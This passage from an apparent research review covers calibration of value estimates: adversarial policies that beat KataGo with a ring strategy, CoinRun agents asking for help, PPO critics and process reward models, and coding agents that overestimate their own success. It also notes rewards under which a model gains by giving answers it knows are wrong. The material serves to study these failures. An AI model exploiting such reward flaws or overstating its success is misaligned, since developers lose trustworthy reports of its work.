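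The defences did have some effect. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent, but it won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The attacker in the first row won 27% at 65,536 positions per move, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Defending against any one fixed attacker also took little computation. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but their defended programs did not generalize even from one kind of ring to another, although the rings differ only slightly to a human and are all about equally easy to handle.

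In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later combined convolutional and transformer layers in a small network and trained it on a million human games. In games started from 24 positions where the ring already existed, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network of the same depth 70.4% of the time and the mixed network 23.9% of the time. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. The original attacker also won only 2.5% of games against Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer at 512 visits, but further training produced an attacker that won 78% even when the transformer used much more search.

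KataGo has released stronger networks since its May 2024 network, including a large new one in April 2026. Their ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, which may share the same weakness, so a higher rating does not show that a new attacker would fail.

### Could the agent have noticed?

KataGo's network does contain some information about the rings. Wang and colleagues compared its internal activity on two positions that differed only by one stone, which completed the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. Training on attack positions changed the same channels. A monitor might be able to use such signals, but Wang and colleagues knew where to look only because they already had the attack. The same activity was available to the value head, and its estimate was still close to certainty.

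In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent in CoinRun can recognize an unfamiliar situation in time to ask for help. They trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert chose the next action whenever a measure of the agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold. They set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training and compared methods at equal rates of asking for help.

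Five of the measures were based on the probabilities the policy gave to its possible actions. With one, for example, the agent asked for help when even the most likely action had a low probability. The agent did better with each of the five than it did without help, and there was no significant difference between them. But it asked mostly when it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it passed the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the real difference from training.

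Trinh and colleagues next tried an anomaly detector, which encodes the observations from training, fits the smallest sphere around them and scores new observations by their distance from the sphere's centre. The detector did barely better than the policy's probabilities on the raw image. It did better on the agent's internal representation of the image, but its requests still showed no connection with the appearance of the coin.

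Asking for help at random worked about as well as using the anomaly detector and significantly better than using the policy's probabilities. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some bring in the expert before the agent has passed the coin. A signal that appears only at the wall can correctly indicate trouble but come too late to be as useful as random requests.

To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels themselves to decide when the expert should take over. Such training would be impossible for a truly unfamiliar environment, but it shows what information is available. Both systems did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. The system that received the raw image handed control to the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The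 system that received only the agent's internal representation did so less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to hand over control near ledges, where the coin often lay.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably does not include the coin. If so, no measure of uncertainty based on that representation could respond to a misplaced coin. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a system that does well by asking for help near ledges would gain little from detecting a faint trace of the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would, so they must have responded to it a little.

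Signals from the agent are therefore limited by what it has learned to represent. Training rewards an agent for representing what helps it predict or obtain reward, and a coin that is always at the wall adds no information beyond the wall's position. The raw image still shows the coin, but a detector that looks for anything unusual in it has to pick out a few pixels of coin among changing backgrounds, ground colours and monsters. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since turned the problem into a benchmark covering several environments, in which an agent must learn when to hand over control without having interacted with the expert during training.

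### What an attacker finds and what ordinary use would meet

A win rate of 97% against KataGo does not mean that KataGo's estimates are usually wrong. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before them. Finding the ring attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Suppose KataGo's 99% forecasts come true 99% of the time in ordinary games, and then one game in 10,000 includes a ring that makes it lose. The success rate of those forecasts falls only to 98.99%, which no ordinary calibration test would detect. Against the attacker, KataGo gives similar forecasts for most of the game but wins about 3% of the time. The same value head produces both results because its calibration depends on which situations occur, and an opponent can choose them.

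Once someone has found such a weakness, others can use it without much computation. An expert Go player on Wang's team learned the ring strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, this player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. The original attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

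In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to make the critic's estimates wrong, and nobody had to search for a position that would do so. A coding agent's critic could also fail without an attacker. If every training repository had thorough tests, the critic could learn to value passing tests instead of correct patches. In a repository whose tests miss the fault, it would then give a high estimate to a patch that does not work.

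## Critics and step graders for language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. If a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Critics and process reward models both estimate this probability, but they are trained on different data and used for different purposes.

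### Predicting success from a partial answer

A critic serves one language model during its training. In PPO, a widely used training algorithm, the language model writes answers, a checker marks them right or wrong, and the critic learns to predict the mark from every point in the text. The critic is usually another copy of the language model with an output layer that produces a single number. In the common setup without discounting, each token gets a credit of

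$$A_t = R - V(s_t),$$

where $R$ is the mark and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate just before the token. If the estimate was 0.3 and the answer turns out right, the credit is 0.7, and training makes the token more likely. The critic's target in this setup is the mark itself. It contains no other estimate and no maximum, so maximization bias cannot enter the target as it does in Q-learning.

Developers usually train a process reward model in advance, on partial solutions with a label for each step. Some labels come from people who judge whether a step is correct, and others from a language model that continues the solution several times. Developers then use the reward model to grade answers from many language models, for example to pick the best of 64 answers. The reward model stays the same when the language model it grades changes.

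With text, unlike a robot's surroundings, a researcher can return to exactly the same state as often as needed. To measure a partial answer's value, the researcher lets the solver finish it $K$ times and calculates the fraction of correct results. If the true chance of a correct result is $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. For $p = 0.5$, that is 0.18 with 8 continuations and 0.125 with 16.

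### Process reward models on hard problems

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open process reward model, on partial answers from six solvers, using 8 continuations of each. The familiar problems came from MATH500, a set of competition problems, and the unfamiliar ones from AIME, a harder American competition. The table gives each solver's single-answer success rate and the grader's expected calibration error (ECE) before and after recalibration.

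| Solver | MATH500 success | ECE before | ECE after | AIME success | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
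| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Most of the original error was overestimation, which accounted for 97% of the squared error for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. Park and colleagues conclude that the scores are most inflated for weak solvers and hard problems. The table supports this for hard problems, with one exception, and for weak solvers on MATH500. But on AIME, the errors are largest for the two R1 models, which learned to write long chains of reasoning from a stronger model. Perhaps the grader detects the smallest model's mistakes on hard problems but misses subtler ones in fluent reasoning.

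To recalibrate the grader, Park and colleagues collected answers from the solver to 500 MATH training problems and measured success rates along the way. They then fine-tuned the grader to output three quantiles of the success rate (10%, 50% and 90%) instead of one score. For the quantile $\beta$, an estimate $r$ and a measured rate $\tilde p$, the loss is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde p - r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ r - \tilde p).$$

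With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. It is therefore lowest when the measured rate falls below the estimate in 10% of similar cases. This gives a learned lower bound on success. Park and colleagues prove a guarantee for this bound that holds when new problems come from the same source as the calibration problems, which is not the case for AIME problems.

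Even so, the median estimates improved greatly on AIME. Standard methods that rescale every score in the same way did worse there, because a score of 0.8 can correspond to different chances of success on easy and hard problems. The fine-tuned grader can take the problem type and the step's position into account.

The low errors on AIME are less impressive than they look, though, because a grader that gave every partial answer a 0 would have an ECE equal to the average success rate, which is roughly the rate in the table. The recalibrated grader's error is clearly lower than that only for R1-Qwen-7B, and it is higher for Llama-3.1-8B. When Park and colleagues gave every bin of estimates equal weight, however few estimates it held, the error on AIME after recalibration was still 0.13 to 0.40. The grader had learned that these solvers rarely succeed on such problems, but its occasional high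 scores were probably still unreliable.

Inflated scores also waste the benefit of repeated attempts. If each answer is right with probability $p$, the number of answers needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $C = 0.99$, this is 2 answers if $p = 0.9$ and 44 if $p = 0.1$. With the original scores, the rule gave an average of only 1.25 answers per AIME problem. With 64 answers, R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy would have risen from 14% to 27%. With the 10% quantile of the recalibrated grader, the rule gave 58 to 64 answers, so it saved little computation but no longer stopped too early.

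Quantile regression fits each quantile separately, so the 90% quantile can come out below the 50% one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For numbers on a line, the plan with the least movement keeps them in order, moving the lowest tenth of one distribution to the lowest tenth of the other. The method learns such an order-preserving map from the grader's internal activity to success rates, and a developer can get any quantile from it without retraining.

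This reduced the average ECE by 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for their own version of quantile regression. On AIME, the error was still between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six solvers. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because Ma and colleagues used a simpler form of quantile regression and even their unadjusted errors were larger (0.77 instead of 0.51 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME). They note that the method cannot repair a grader that ranks answers badly. With a different grader, ReasonEval-7B, the method worsened the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 from 0.14 to 0.22.

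### Why many training recipes dropped critics

A PPO critic is often as large as the language model it is trained with, and it is hard to train well. GRPO, a popular alternative, replaces the critic's estimate with the average score of several sampled answers to the same problem. If 2 of 8 answers are right, every token in a right answer gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25, before rescaling. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, estimate that GRPO takes about 60% as much computation as PPO. However, if a wrong answer has nine good steps and one bad one, GRPO gives all ten the same negative credit.

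Several papers from 2026 report that PPO critics mostly fail to find the bad step in a solution. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 20 continuations per point to estimate values at about 5,000 points in solutions to about 1,000 mathematics problems. On data it had not trained on, a PPO critic had an average absolute error of 0.161. Using the average score of 40 answers to the same problem gave an error of 0.164, and the two estimates were nearly identical. The critic had learned how hard each problem was, which is useful, but it added almost no information about individual steps. Training the critic on the same data lowered its error only to 0.152.

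Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this problem value flattening, where the measured chance of success changes sharply within an answer but the critic's estimate hardly moves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, give an example in which a solver correctly derived $\sin^2 x = 0$ and then wrongly concluded that $x = 0$ was the only solution. Its measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. The critic got the direction of such changes right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% by the end. Measurement noise can make a good critic look wrong when the true change is tiny, but in a separate test with a fixed solver, counting only changes larger than the noise raised a standard critic's accuracy from 50.5% to just 51.2%.

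Li and colleagues trace part of the flattening to the training loss. Every point in an answer has the same target, the final mark $R$. For estimates $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, the average loss splits into

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalizes any variation within the answer. For a correct answer, estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 have a loss of 0.34, while a flat 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

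This penalty cannot fully explain the flattening, because correct estimates still have the lowest loss over many answers. Suppose every answer starts with a 50% chance of success, which halfway through becomes either 90% or 10%, equally often. A critic that tracks the change has an average loss of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for one that always outputs 0.5. So for its estimates to flatten, the critic must also fail to learn the difference in training. Li and colleagues suggest one reason this happens. Neighbouring points differ by a single token and produce nearly the same update, so training on all of them adds less information than training on the same number of unrelated points. In a simple maze game, the critic's estimates also became flatter as the maze got larger under the same training settings.

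Their remedy is to train the critic on only three widely spaced points per answer. This reduced its squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Wang and colleagues instead build each estimate up from changes. By Bayes' rule, a token $a_t$ changes the log-odds of success by

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}.$$

If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the chance rises to 67%. The critic learns a change for each token and adds these changes up. With a fixed solver, it got the direction right for 53.9% of the changes larger than the noise, so most of the problem remains.

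Training can also teach a critic to predict the wrong quantity. Some recipes discard answers that reach the length limit because their marks are noisy. If half of all answers run out of space and fail, and 80% of the rest are right, the true chance of success is 40%, but a critic trained only on finished answers learns 80%. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found that when they discarded unfinished answers from the training of both the language model and the critic, the share of unfinished answers approached 100%, even as marks for the finished ones improved. Keeping unfinished answers in the critic's training, along with two changes that limit the influence of noisy problems, made PPO stable on coding, mathematics and search tasks. Critics therefore remain an option for long tasks. *T1* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, uses a full-size critic and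 can train it before the agent's own training starts.

### Critics that reason before scoring

An ordinary critic reads a partial answer and outputs a number in one pass through its network. Shan and colleagues argue that one pass is too little computation, because some value functions require more sequential steps than it can perform, however large the network. They use specially constructed problems, so their argument does not prove that judging mathematics answers requires that many steps. But when they trained single-pass critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for the same fixed solver, the larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between random seeds.

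Their alternative is a generative critic, a language model that writes its reasoning about the partial answer and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the solver's size and recent average success rate. Reinforcement learning trains the critic with the reward $1 - (R - \hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is the score divided by 10. The table gives both critics' mean squared error on four datasets, ordered by distance from the training data.

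| Dataset | Shift from training | One-shot critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| MATH500 | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| GPQA (science questions) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 |

The generative critic does better on every dataset, and its relative advantage is larger on the three unfamiliar ones. But the errors do not rise steadily with distance from the training data, since both critics have their largest error on MATH500 and their smallest on AIME, which is further from that data.

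A critic's squared errors on datasets of different difficulty are hard to compare because they depend on how much the true success rates vary. Suppose that on a hard dataset 90% of partial answers have no chance of success and the rest have a 50% chance. A critic that always outputs 0.05 then has a squared error of 0.0225. If half the partial answers on another dataset have a 10% chance and half have a 90% chance, the best constant estimate has an error of 0.16. A critic with an error of 0.08 on the second dataset therefore shows more skill than one with an error of 0.025 on the first, which is worse than always outputting 0.05. Dividing each error by the variance of the true success rates would make the comparison fairer. Squared error also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

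Shan and colleagues also asked GPT-5, a much stronger model than the solver but no longer a leading one, to estimate the solver's chances of success without training for the task. Its squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 with hints about the solver's size and success rate. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic's error was 0.058 without the hints and 0.051 with them. Skill at mathematics is evidently not enough to predict where another model will fail, and training on that model's results helped far more than a short description of it.

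The generative critic also picked the best of eight continuations more often, 33% of the time compared with 20% for the one-shot critic and 12.5% for chance. A solver trained with it averaged 51.9% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for PPO with a one-shot critic. Each training step took about twice as much computation as a PPO step.

### Where the overestimates come from

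Park and colleagues averaged over all the partial answers they sampled, so choosing the highest score cannot explain the overestimates they measured. When a developer picks the answer with the highest score, that choice would add to the overestimates.

A grader that does not know its solver is a better explanation. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error for a partial answer $c$ into two parts. Let $q_1$ be the chance of success for the solver that produced the training labels, $q_2$ the chance for the solver now at work, and $r$ the score:

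$$r(c) - q_2(c) = \big[r(c) - q_1(c)\big] + \big[q_1(c) - q_2(c)\big].$$

If the solver that produced the labels had an 80% chance of success, the current solver has a 30% chance and the grader's score is 0.85, then the score is 0.55 too high. The grader accounts for 0.05 of that error and the change of solver for 0.50. *$V_0$* (2026) similarly argues that, in general, a reward model that ignores the solver cannot distinguish a problem that is hard for a weak model from one that is hard for a strong model.

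When Qiao and colleagues kept the solver the same, the errors centred on zero for familiar problems and were much larger for unfamiliar ones. With a weaker solver, the scores were too high on both kinds of problem, especially the unfamiliar ones. This suggests that changing the solver biases the scores upwards and that unfamiliar problems make the errors worse. But the two comparisons used different datasets, so they do not cleanly separate the causes.

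Scores can be too high even when the grader sees a finished answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a solver with a judge that estimates the probability that a finished answer is correct. They had calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers by other models. On problems that the solver mostly failed, the judge's average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The meaning of the labels may also matter. A grader that learned to recognize correct steps can rightly give the first line of an AIME solution a score of nearly 1, but that score is a poor forecast of success if the solver solves such problems 5% of the time.

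Qiao and colleagues' remedy is to combine scores from an ensemble, giving more weight to members that fit held-out data well and then to members with lower scores. This reduced the average expected calibration error on four benchmarks from 0.257 to 0.186 and raised accuracy when choosing among 16 answers from 55.0% to 56.5%. But all the members learn from the same solver's labels, so they can share the error that a weaker solver introduces, which reweighting cannot remove.

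## Agents' forecasts of their own success

A developer who has no trained critic or grader can ask the language model how likely it is to succeed. Today such forecasts usually come from a prompt alone, but in an influential early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a model to make them. They added an extra output to a 52-billion-parameter model and trained it to predict, from a question alone, how often the model would answer correctly. They measured the true rate by sampling 30 answers per question.

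After a model was trained on trivia, its forecasts were well calibrated on new trivia questions but not on other kinds of task. The table compares training on trivia with training on every task listed except GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, broad training | Brier score, broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
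| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The model trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems in nearly the right order by its chance of solving them, but its probabilities were far off. Most of its errors on unfamiliar tasks were underestimates. Broader training improved the forecasts on GSM8K but changed them from mostly too low to too high, so a model can either underestimate or overestimate its success on unfamiliar tasks.

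A model's forecast of its own success might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of similar ability on different data and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's forecasts averaged about 47% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the other got right. The forecasts therefore contained only a little information about the particular model.

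### Forecasts before and during coding tasks

An agent that forecasts its success at a coding task must predict many of its own actions rather than a single answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models in three experiments, using only prompts.

Barkan and colleagues asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. The researchers warned in the prompt that failing a task the model had expected to solve would have serious consequences, yet every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimate shrank steadily as general ability rose among Claude models, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to solve them. This ranking also improved with ability among Claude models, although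 most of them still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve a short task before giving its forecast, so the results may not hold for models that reason first.

Another experiment gave each model a series of nine contracts. It could decline a contract or accept it, earning \$1 for a correct program and losing \$1 for a wrong one. Half the tasks were ones that all the models could solve, and half were ones that none could, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the solvable tasks and a share $b$ of the others, its expected profit per contract is

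$$\tfrac12 a - \tfrac12 b,$$

with a maximum of \$0.50. Good ranking alone earns nothing here. A model that forecasts 90% for every solvable task and 70% for every other one has a perfect AUROC, but both numbers are above 50%, so it accepts every contract and makes no profit.

The models saw the result of each contract they accepted and were prompted to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, but all of them still overestimated their chances of success at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. Its ability to rank contracts by likely success, measured by AUROC, did not improve, so the gain came from being more selective. In general, the models' decisions were somewhat risk-averse but close to rational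 given their forecasts, so their poor results came mainly from the forecasts.

The last experiment followed ten models through 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. After each tool use, the model gave a new forecast of its eventual success. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking their tasks by likelihood of success after finishing than after one step.

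The Sonnet models' forecasts rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. The forecasts' AUROC therefore improved early in the work, then fell below its starting value as forecasts on failed tasks approached those on solved tasks. Models with hidden reasoning forecast their success no better than models without it, and sometimes worse.

### One hundred harder tasks

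Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose repairs change 107 lines in four files on average. For each of three models, one agent attempted the tasks, and other agents built on the same model had to forecast the result. The forecasters could read the repository but not run the tests. The table gives their average forecasts.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
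|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs first | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Forecasts fell during the work by similar amounts whether the agent was going to succeed or fail, so a falling forecast gave little warning of failure. Claude's even fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). By three quarters of the way through, Claude was underestimating its chances. Its average forecast then jumped to 61% for the finished patch, perhaps because the final reviewer saw only the task and the patch, not the difficulties in producing it.

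The forecasts also ranked the tasks poorly. The table shows AUROCs with the 95% intervals that the paper reports.

| Forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After, looking for bugs first | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

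All three models ranked the tasks by chance of success more accurately before the agent attempted them than after, though they had less information beforehand. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a forecaster gave the agent a 45% chance of success because it would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. After the attempt, a reviewer found the patch's logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

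Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a number made the forecasts less inflated. The ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a patch that added a field to a list in a library catalogue's code. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly noticed that another function would still leave the field out, and gave the patch 25%. Bug-hunting reviews cost about twice as much as ordinary ones (\$0.52 against \$0.23 per task).

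An agent's average forecast can fall because it doubts the bad patches or because it doubts every patch equally. For GPT, the prompt lowered forecasts by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so it added almost no information about which patches would fail. The reductions were 5 and 18 points for Gemini and 8 and 16 for Claude, which suggests that these two models found some real faults. However, the difference between successes and failures was not statistically significant for either model.

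Kaddour and colleagues also combined the forecasts made before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but it did not improve on the ranking from the forecast made before the work. Taking the higher one gave each model its best ranking in the comparison (AUROC of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude) but its worst calibration. These gains are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a rule that makes forecasts more cautious does not necessarily improve their ranking.

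Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before starting work, all three models gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models searched for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study grew more confident as work proceeded, while Claude Opus 4.5 in the other study grew less confident. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, and in one the agent judged its own work in progress while in the other it judged a record of it. A developer who wants to use changes in confidence as a warning sign would have to test them on the particular agent. Self-forecasts can be weak outside software repair too. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent reviewed data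 analyses and forecast how often a repeat would reach a more positive conclusion. Its forecasts correlated at 0.34 with the actual frequencies when the data contained a real effect and at 0.18 when they did not.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

For GPT, a simple correction did better than the search for bugs. Platt scaling takes recorded forecasts and outcomes, fits two numbers $a$ and $b$, and replaces each forecast $p$ by $p'$, where

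$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

This reduced the expected calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt, though a constant forecast of 35% would have an error of 0.

Suppose an agent forecasts an 80% chance of success for each patch in one half of its patches and 66% for each in the other half, but only 40% of the first half and 30% of the second work. Platt scaling with $a = 0.61$ and $b = -1.25$ turns the forecasts into 40% and 30%, so the ECE falls from 0.38 to 0. The AUROC stays at 0.55, because Platt scaling with a positive $a$ preserves the order of the forecasts. The agent gave every patch in the 80% group the same number, so no rescaling can separate the good patches in that group from the bad ones. A developer who wants to accept only patches with a 90% chance of working can see that none qualifies, but still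 can't tell which ones work.

The correction also depends on the tasks that supplied the outcomes. If the agent moves to harder repositories where it succeeds 10% of the time instead of 35%, the corrected forecasts are still 40% and 30%. In the simplest case, successes still get the same mix of forecasts as before, and so do failures. Only their proportions have changed. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of every forecast by the ratio of the new odds of success to the old:

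$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.35/0.65} \approx 0.21,$$

which lowers the forecasts to 12% and 8%. But the developer needs outcomes from the new repositories to learn that the success rate is now 10%. If unfamiliar code also makes bad patches look better to the agent, this adjustment is not enough, and the developer has to fit the whole correction again.

Each new model also needs its own correction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rate their reimplementations of existing programs from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with scores on hidden tests. In these preliminary studies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, but Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. Subtracting the 20 points that correct for Opus 4.8's error would therefore typically make Opus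 5's ratings more than 30 points too low. Opus 5 may have underestimated itself partly because it scored 96.8% in this setting, which left little room to overestimate. On one very large program, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

A separate judge's errors also depend on which agent it is judging. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested three language models as judges of patches by 35 agents for the same 250 software issues. Controlling for differences between issues, the study found that the judges wrongly accepted failed patches from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the other half. A correction fitted to a weak agent's patches can therefore underestimate how often a judge will accept a stronger agent's failed patches.

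A method can adjust each forecast using outcomes on similar past tasks, instead of applying the same correction to every task. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces XConf, which stores a model's past tasks with its stated confidence, the outcome and a short lesson. For a new task, XConf finds the 50 most similar past cases in which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. It then shows the model these cases, asks for a revised forecast, and averages that forecast with the success rate. Unlike Platt scaling, this can change how tasks are ranked, because two tasks with the same stated confidence can have similar past cases that succeeded at different rates. On agent tasks, leaving out the 10% with the lowest estimates raised the success rate by up to 8.7 points.

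For an unfamiliar task, the 50 nearest recorded cases may not be similar at all. The estimate then moves towards the model's usual success rate at that level of confidence, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a coarse but fair starting point. This rate is reasonable only if unfamiliar tasks are about as hard as the recorded ones. They also found that using another model's record usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but fails where the two models make different errors.

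### Training that rewards calibrated forecasts

Training can aim for good forecasts directly. With the usual reward for correctness, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a probability $q$ with its answer and used the reward

$$c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

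$$p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best forecast is $q = p$, which leaves $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other plausible rewards can encourage wrong answers or miscalibrated forecasts. Without the separate reward for correctness, the best expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, so a model can maximize its reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and forecasting 0%. The logarithmic score has a similar problem even with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.5 - \ln 2 \approx -0.19$, while an answer that is certain to be wrong can earn 0. Penalizing the absolute difference between $q$ and $c$ encourages extreme forecasts, since a model with a 60% chance of success does best by forecasting 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence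 calibration* (2026) points out that some published training methods use rewards that do not necessarily encourage calibration.

Damani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on either HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, or mathematics. They tested each version on the kind of question it was trained on and on five or six unfamiliar datasets. Their comparison included a model trained only for correctness, with and without a separate classifier that predicts whether its answers are right.

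| Training data | Method | Familiar: ECE | Familiar: AUROC | Unfamiliar: ECE | Unfamiliar: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | With classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | Calibrated reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | With classifier | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
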